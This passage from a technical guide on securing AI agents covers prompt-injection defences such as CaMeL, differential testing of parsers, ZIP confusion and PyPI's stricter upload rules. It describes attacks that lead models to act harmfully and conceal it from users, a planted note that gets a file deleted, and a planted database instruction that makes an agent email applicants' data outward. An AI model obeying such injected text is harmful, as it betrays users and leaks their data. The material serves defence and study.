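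In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models from late 2025 to do something harmful and, in most scenarios, to hide it from the user. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can send many emails. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and Opus resisted all attacks in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The participants also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. But they had only one turn to fool the model.

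#### What separation would not solve

The two sides agree on more than it seems. David C accepts that training and labels make attacks harder, and neither *IH-Challenge* nor *ASIDE* reports that attacks have stopped. Training is worthwhile, and it may be enough for an agent that only drafts text. But no published test has shown a model resisting every attack from people who keep trying, so a harness shouldn't rely on the model alone to protect payments or passwords.

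Even a model that always knew which text was data would face the harder problem of deciding which data to believe. One successful attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* was a note saying that, under company policy, anyone who reschedules a meeting must record the change by deleting a certain file. The note reads as information about how the company works, and a useful assistant has to act on such information all the time, for example when an email says that a meeting has moved to another room.

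### Planning before reading

Some designs avoid the question by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text and one that reads it but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, implements this idea.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Priya. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how CaMeL handles such a request:

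1. A privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Priya.
2. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The privileged model never sees what they contain.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
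4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and whether the security policy allows the call.

If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to email a competitor as well, it doesn't change the plan. The program contains only one email and, like the command in a parameterised query, is already complete when the data is read.

Attackers still have some influence. The hidden text can make the quarantined model write a false summary. It can also affect which part of the program runs, if the plan has different steps depending on whether the notes mention a deadline. And if the plan takes Priya's address from the notes, an attacker may be able to replace it. The security policy is meant to catch this last case, for example by refusing to send private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

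A simpler rule, which needs no interpreter, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to what that person would have. A shop wouldn't let a stranger issue refunds, so a model that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to issue them. David C credits this rule to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

#### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes agents less capable because they have to plan before seeing any tool results. An ordinary agent that opens a folder and finds the notes missing can search somewhere else. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model's plan already covers that case. Developers must also document what each tool's results will look like, because the privileged model needs this information to write the plan.

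*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance on AgentDojo as comparable with and without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss may shrink further as models get better at planning, but for now a builder should expect agents with CaMeL to fail some tasks that unprotected agents would finish.

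### When one agent reads another's output

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each using CaMeL without any additional security policy. A user asked an orchestrator agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The orchestrator got the records from a database agent, had them summarised and passed the summary to a notification agent that could send both chat messages and emails.

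The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated it as data and didn't change their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into the message containing its instructions for the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan.

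The researchers call this boundary laundering. Text that was untrusted in one agent becomes trusted in the next, although nobody has checked it. The next agent can't tell how unreliable the label is, just as a browser can't tell when a web server has guessed a file's type.

The problem extends beyond this experiment. Suppose a system has at least two agents, one of which uses a tool that returns untrusted data, and users can ask any agent to pass the result of one tool to another tool. Some request will then make an agent put untrusted data into another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that such a system can't guarantee that its plan depends only on trusted text, even if each agent can guarantee this for its own plan.

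#### Sending the data separately

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, such as "Send the attached summary to the attached recipient". The second is a set of named values, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and it records where each value came from as the value moves between agents.

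The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model in each setup. The table combines those results with the tasks completed on AssetOpsBench.

| Setup | Successful attacks, average of five models | Fall in completed tasks, average of five models | Fall in completed tasks, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
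| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | 14.3 points |

Most of the overhead comes from using CaMeL at all, and closing the gap between agents adds little. Every attack that succeeded against the second setup used boundary laundering. The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the zero may reflect the choice of attacks in the test more than GPT-5.5's resistance to attack.

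The zero for multi-CaMeL is better supported because the design explains it, but the software doesn't yet enforce the design perfectly. CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence, so it may wrongly mark a value as trusted. For example, if a program sets a value to "urgent" whenever an email contains a certain word, whoever wrote the email controls that value, even though it doesn't come from the email's text. The guarantee also covers only systems in which each agent takes orders from a single parent, not those in which agents share a message board or talk to one another freely.

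Agents can also misread each other without an attacker. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, a specialist couldn't find data for the dates or equipment in the request, so it returned data for nearby dates or similar equipment. The orchestrator had written its plan in advance and continued as if it had received the requested data. Specialists should therefore list the dates and equipment each result covers in separate fields, so the harness can compare them with the request.

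A builder can use the same separation without adopting all of CaMeL. When the coding agent finishes its work on the shop's website, the harness can send the release-notes agent a fixed instruction that the developer wrote, with the coding agent's report attached as data. The harness can take the task's status from the JSON block and leave the command for rerunning the tests out of the report. Unlike CaMeL, this version lets the release-notes agent read the untrusted report directly, so that agent's only tool should be one that saves a draft. If a stranger planted a sentence in the code that the coding agent read, the sentence may still end up in the draft, where a person can delete it before the notes go out.

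## Testing whether readers agree, and tightening rules without breaking users

A builder who has labelled, parsed, encoded and isolated an agent's output may still be wrong about how its readers behave. Differential testing can check this by giving all the readers the same inputs and comparing what they extract. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies this method to programs that read Python's pickle format, and explains that a result from one implementation that differs from the others indicates a potential bug.

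The tester doesn't need to know the right answer or have the source code. Unlike the 2009 search with a solver, the method doesn't need a model of each program's rules. Its main weakness is that it can't detect a mistake every reader makes, because then they all agree.

### Three readers and five refund calls

Suppose the shop tests three readers of its refund calls: the permission check, the payment program and the approval screen. The check allows refunds up to £100 and sends larger ones to the screen, where a person decides. The tester puts the payment program in a test mode that moves no money, gives every call to all three readers, and records the amount each one reads.

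| Test call | Permission check | Payment program | Approval screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One amount, 40 | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| 2. Two amounts, 40 and then 4,000 | £40 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| 3. The amount 40, written as text | Rejects it | £40 | £40 |
| 4. One amount, 250.50 | £250.50 | £250.50 | £250 |
| 5. A call that stops halfway | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |

If the tester recorded only whether each reader accepted a call, the only difference would be in call 3. The tester would miss the £4,000 refund in call 2, because all three readers accept that call. Earlier tools for comparing parsers had this weakness because they checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded or failed. *dippy_gram* (Kallus and Smith, 2023) also compared the programs' output and found many bugs in Python libraries that parse web addresses.

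The next table counts the calls on which each pair agrees.

| | Permission check | Payment program | Approval screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | – | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Payment program | 3 of 5 | – | 4 of 5 |
| Approval screen | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | – |

By this count the check and the screen are the worst pair, but the count gives every disagreement the same weight. The tester should rank them by how much more the acting reader does than the checker allowed:

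- **Call 2** gains an attacker £3,960. The screen has the correct sum, but nobody would look at it, because the check lets a £40 refund through without approval.
- **Call 4** gains 50p, since the reviewer approves £250 and the customer receives £250.50.
- **Call 3** gains nothing. The check stops the call, and an honest customer has to wait for a refund.

A long test can produce thousands of differences with only a few causes. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), a tool for comparing web servers, records which pairs of servers disagree about each input. It then groups inputs with the same pattern, because they probably trigger the same bug. The grouping saves work but can't replace the ranking. Calls 2 and 3 have the same pattern, since in both the other two readers agree with each other but not with the check, yet only call 2 loses the shop money.

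A language model is harder to include because it doesn't report a structure. The tester can give it harmless copies of its tools and record which ones it calls and with which values. Since the model's behaviour varies, each input needs many runs. Even if 300 independent runs produce no wrong calls, the true rate of wrong calls could still be about 1%.

### Fifty programs that read ZIP archives

ZIP is an old and widely used format, and its readers have come to interpret files very differently. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages. The paper's tool, ZipDiff, repeatedly altered archives, ran every parser on each version in an isolated container, and compared the extracted files.

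The researchers sorted the causes into 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them new, and tested 50 parsers in pairs on samples of each type. According to the appendix by You and colleagues, at least one type affected 1,221 of the 1,225 pairs.

*Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* (Larson, 2025) explains where some of the ambiguity comes from. A ZIP archive describes its files twice, once in the index at the end and once beside each file's contents. ZIP also lets a program add a new version of a file without removing the old one, so two entries can have the same name. The standard is unclear about what a reader should do when these descriptions or entries conflict.

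Some of the disagreements defeated security checks in real products. Researchers (You et al.) got archives past secure email gateways, falsified what office documents appeared to contain, and altered signed Java archives so that they still passed the signature check in Spring Boot, a toolkit for Java applications. After they reported the problems, Gmail and two other email providers paid them rewards, and Go, LibreOffice and Spring Boot each acknowledged a vulnerability.

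The researchers proposed seven mitigations. Larson points out a result that favours strictness. The parser with the fewest disagreements was ronomon/zip, whose developers deliberately reject many ambiguous archives. As a result, it can't open some ZIP files that other programs accept.

### How the Python Package Index tightened its rules

Programmers download Python packages from a public repository, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Many packages are wheels, which are ZIP archives with a different file extension. In 2025 two engineers, one at Google and one at Netflix, reported that the installer uv extracted some archives differently from most other Python tools. A scanner could therefore miss a malicious file that uv would install. Astral's *uv security advisory* announced a fix in version 0.8.6 and warned that other installers might need similar changes.

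The first installer to reject bad archives would have risked losing users, like the first browser to stop guessing. PyPI could instead reject bad archives at upload, for all installers at once.

Its staff first measured how many packages the new rules would affect. They checked the 15,000 most popular projects. Of the 13,468 that published wheels, eight (about 0.06%) had problems. Popular projects may be better maintained than the rest, so Larson also describes a service that scanned new uploads from every project. Its results were similar, although PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) acknowledges more cases among less popular projects.

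PyPI began enforcing its ZIP rules in August 2025. It rejects an archive if any of these apply:

- Its internal records are invalid.
- Two files in it have the same name.
- The index and the entries beside the files don't match.
- It has extra data after the end, or more than one end record.
- A pointer to the end record of a large archive is wrong.

A wheel also contains a RECORD file that lists what should be in the package. The packaging standard required installers to refuse a wheel that didn't match its RECORD, but Larson found that no popular installer checked. For this rule, PyPI chose to send warning emails for six months and announced that it would reject new mismatched wheels from 1 February 2026.

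| Rule | Leading projects affected | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicate file names | 2 of 13,468 (0.015%) | Immediate rejection |
| Contents must match RECORD | 6 of 13,468 (0.045%) | Six months of warnings, then rejection |

Both numbers are tiny, so the difference in treatment had more to do with risk. PyPI considered ambiguous archives a security problem and RECORD mismatches mainly violations of the standard. In the first weeks, it rejected more uploads than before but saw no major disruption to popular packages.

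PyPI continued this approach in 2026, when it limited version names to 128 characters after finding only two longer ones among about 9.9 million releases. It plans further checks to reduce disagreements between parsers.

The protection covers only packages from PyPI. Companies often run their own package stores, and Astral urges users of those stores to check them separately. According to a February 2026 Python Enhancement Proposal, a design document for Python, neither uv nor pip, Python's standard installer, verifies the checksums in RECORD. An agent builder who puts a strict check in a gateway should likewise find out which tool calls bypass it.

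### Shared conformance tests

Differential testing shows when readers disagree, but not which one is wrong. A conformance test includes the correct result, taken from a standard, so everyone writing a reader can work towards the same result.

Browser makers share a collection of tests called web-platform-tests, some of which cover content sniffing. A typical test supplies a response with a particular label and bytes, then checks what the browser does with it. Browser makers can use such a collection to repeat checks like Böck's 2018 comparison of four browsers on every new version. Some of the tests are plain lists of labels and their correct interpretations, so developers of servers and libraries can use them too. WHATWG normally expects tests to accompany any change to a standard, and a public website shows which browsers pass.

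MCP now has a similar arrangement. Its maintainers had found that two libraries could both claim to follow the specification and still behave differently. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-2484* therefore requires a test before any change to observable behaviour becomes final. The change's sponsor must also provide a file with a row for every MUST and SHOULD in the change, giving the test for that requirement or the reason there isn't one. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence. Carleton (2026), who leads the testing work, describes the July 2026 version of MCP as the first release under this rule.

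MCP ranks its official libraries partly by their test results. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a library must pass every applicable test for the top tier and 80% of them for the second. It can drop a tier if tests on its latest stable release keep failing for four weeks.

The client and server in one library can score very differently. In an August 2026 audit, reported in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the PHP library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of the 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned OAuth, which handles authorisation. The low score therefore mostly reflects authorisation failures and is weak evidence of whether the client reads tool results correctly.

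Passing every test wouldn't answer that question anyway. The tests cover messages between clients and servers, and they aren't required for older parts of the specification. Violating a SHOULD produces only a warning. The tests don't check what a client displays, and a test server can't detect which field of a result the client passes to its model. Cursor and Claude Code, which gave their models different fields, could therefore both pass.

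Builders have to test that last part themselves. The random markers that exposed the problem in Cursor work well for this, and testers can also look for them on the screen and in the log. Carleton also announced hosted tests for clients and servers already in use, which would catch cases where a library passes on its own but a product has configured it badly.

### Three ways to introduce a stricter rule

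When tests show that readers disagree, someone has to change at least one of them, and the change may break outputs that used to work. The main ways to handle this differ in who has to act and when.

| Method | Example | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| The producer opts in | Nosniff | How much of the producer's content has the correct label |
| The reader warns, then refuses | PyPI's RECORD rule | How many producers would fail, and whether warnings reach them |
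| The reader is strict from the first version | MCP's comparison of headers and body | How often the rule rejects correct output |

#### Letting producers opt in

Nosniff does not affect existing sites, but adoption has been slow. Web Almanac's 2025 *Security* chapter reports the header on nearly half of sites, 17 years after Microsoft introduced it. It is the most common security header in the survey, up 2.3 percentage points since 2024. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found it on 311,659 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, or 38%. The two surveys cover different sets of sites, which may explain the difference.

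Defaults spread a setting faster than advice does. Helme found a header for reporting network errors on 289,021 sites, and about 97% of those sites sent the reports to Cloudflare, which turns the feature on for its customers. Developers of agent libraries who want strict parsing to spread should therefore make it the default and let users opt out.

But a header's popularity doesn't prove that it helps. Another 163,114 sites still send a header for a protection that browsers have removed. Nosniff still works, but it has no reporting mode, so a site owner gets no message when a browser blocks a mislabelled script. The owner needs to check the labels on every kind of file before turning the header on, then test the site again with it on.

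#### Warning before refusing

A warning period gives producers time to fix their output while old versions keep working, but it may never end. DMARC lets the owner of an internet domain tell mail servers what to do with messages that fail a check for forged senders. Of the 398,597 domains with a DMARC policy in Helme's survey, 51.4% have one set only to monitor, so the policy itself doesn't block forgeries. Some owners may be gathering data before they tighten the policy, but nothing forces them to tighten it.

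PyPI avoided this by announcing the refusal date along with the first warnings. It could also email the maintainers who needed to act. Warnings in a log that nobody reads would have achieved very little, however long the warning period.

MCP gives advance notice of a stricter rule for iss, a field that identifies the server that issued a login response. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to validate the field now and says that a future version will expect them to reject responses without it, but gives no date for the change. MCP does require at least twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it.

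#### Starting strict

Strict rules cause the least disruption when they are introduced before anyone depends on the tolerant behaviour. MCP requires servers to reject a request whose headers and body differ. It introduced this rule together with the headers, so no older client relied on sending mismatched copies.

MCP was not a new protocol by then, which suggests that a new version can also provide a fresh start. The July 2026 release already broke compatibility in other ways, and every request includes its protocol version, so a server can apply the new rules only to requests that use the new version. The maintainers froze the text in May and allowed ten weeks for testing. On release day, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that its TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries supported the new version. Developers still had to rewrite code, and the maintainers say they don't want such releases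 to become normal.

The builder of a harness can often measure the effect of a strict rule without exposing users to it. To do this, they run the strict parser alongside the old one on real tool calls and use only the old one's results. Suppose the strict parser would have rejected 60 of 200,000 calls in a week, and 55 of those came from one outdated tool that adds a stray comma. Fixing that tool before the rule takes effect would prevent most of the disruption. The other five calls are worth inspecting because they may include a repeated amount or a truncated path. If one of those faults could cause serious damage, the builder should block it immediately and delay the rest of the rule.

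### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use the following list for a new agent, and again after a change of model, parser, client or display, since each of these changes a reader. The reviewer should ask for the evidence in the second column rather than accept a statement that the team has "handled" a step. If any evidence is missing, the reviewer should ask for the name of the person responsible and a date.

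| Step | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|
| List the readers | A diagram traces every copy of the output, including logs and summaries, and shows what each reader receives |
| Rank the pairs | The team has a written account of every checker, each powerful reader behind it, and the worst result if they disagree |
| Label each part | In a test, a command written as an example appears on the screen and never reaches the shell |
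| Compare duplicate values | The harness rejects test messages whose copies differ, or generates one copy from the other |
| Refuse double readings | The parser rejects repeated names, unknown fields, wrong types and text after the end of a call |
| Parse once | The code gives the same parsed values to the permission check, the approval screen and the tool |
| Control repairs | The permission check runs after any repair, and a log counts repairs by type |
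| Encode for each destination | A test name with markup, an apostrophe, a line break and a control code causes no change in behaviour in the chat window, database, terminal or log |
| Isolate active content | A script in a model-written page can't read another conversation, and the chat window doesn't fetch an image from an address the model wrote |
| Limit the damage | The payment system refuses a refund above the daily cap even when the harness approves it |
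| Protect model readers | A table shows which untrusted text each model reads and which tools it can use, with the number of attacks tried and the number that succeeded |
| Separate data between agents | A sentence planted in a tool's result never appears in the next agent's instructions |
| Test agreement | A dated table covers the important pairs, with an explanation and a decision for every disagreement |
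| Run shared tests | The product's own client and server, in their released configuration, pass the current MCP tests, with a reason for each exception |
| Tighten safely | The team has counted the outputs a new rule would reject, contacted the producers and set a date for refusal |
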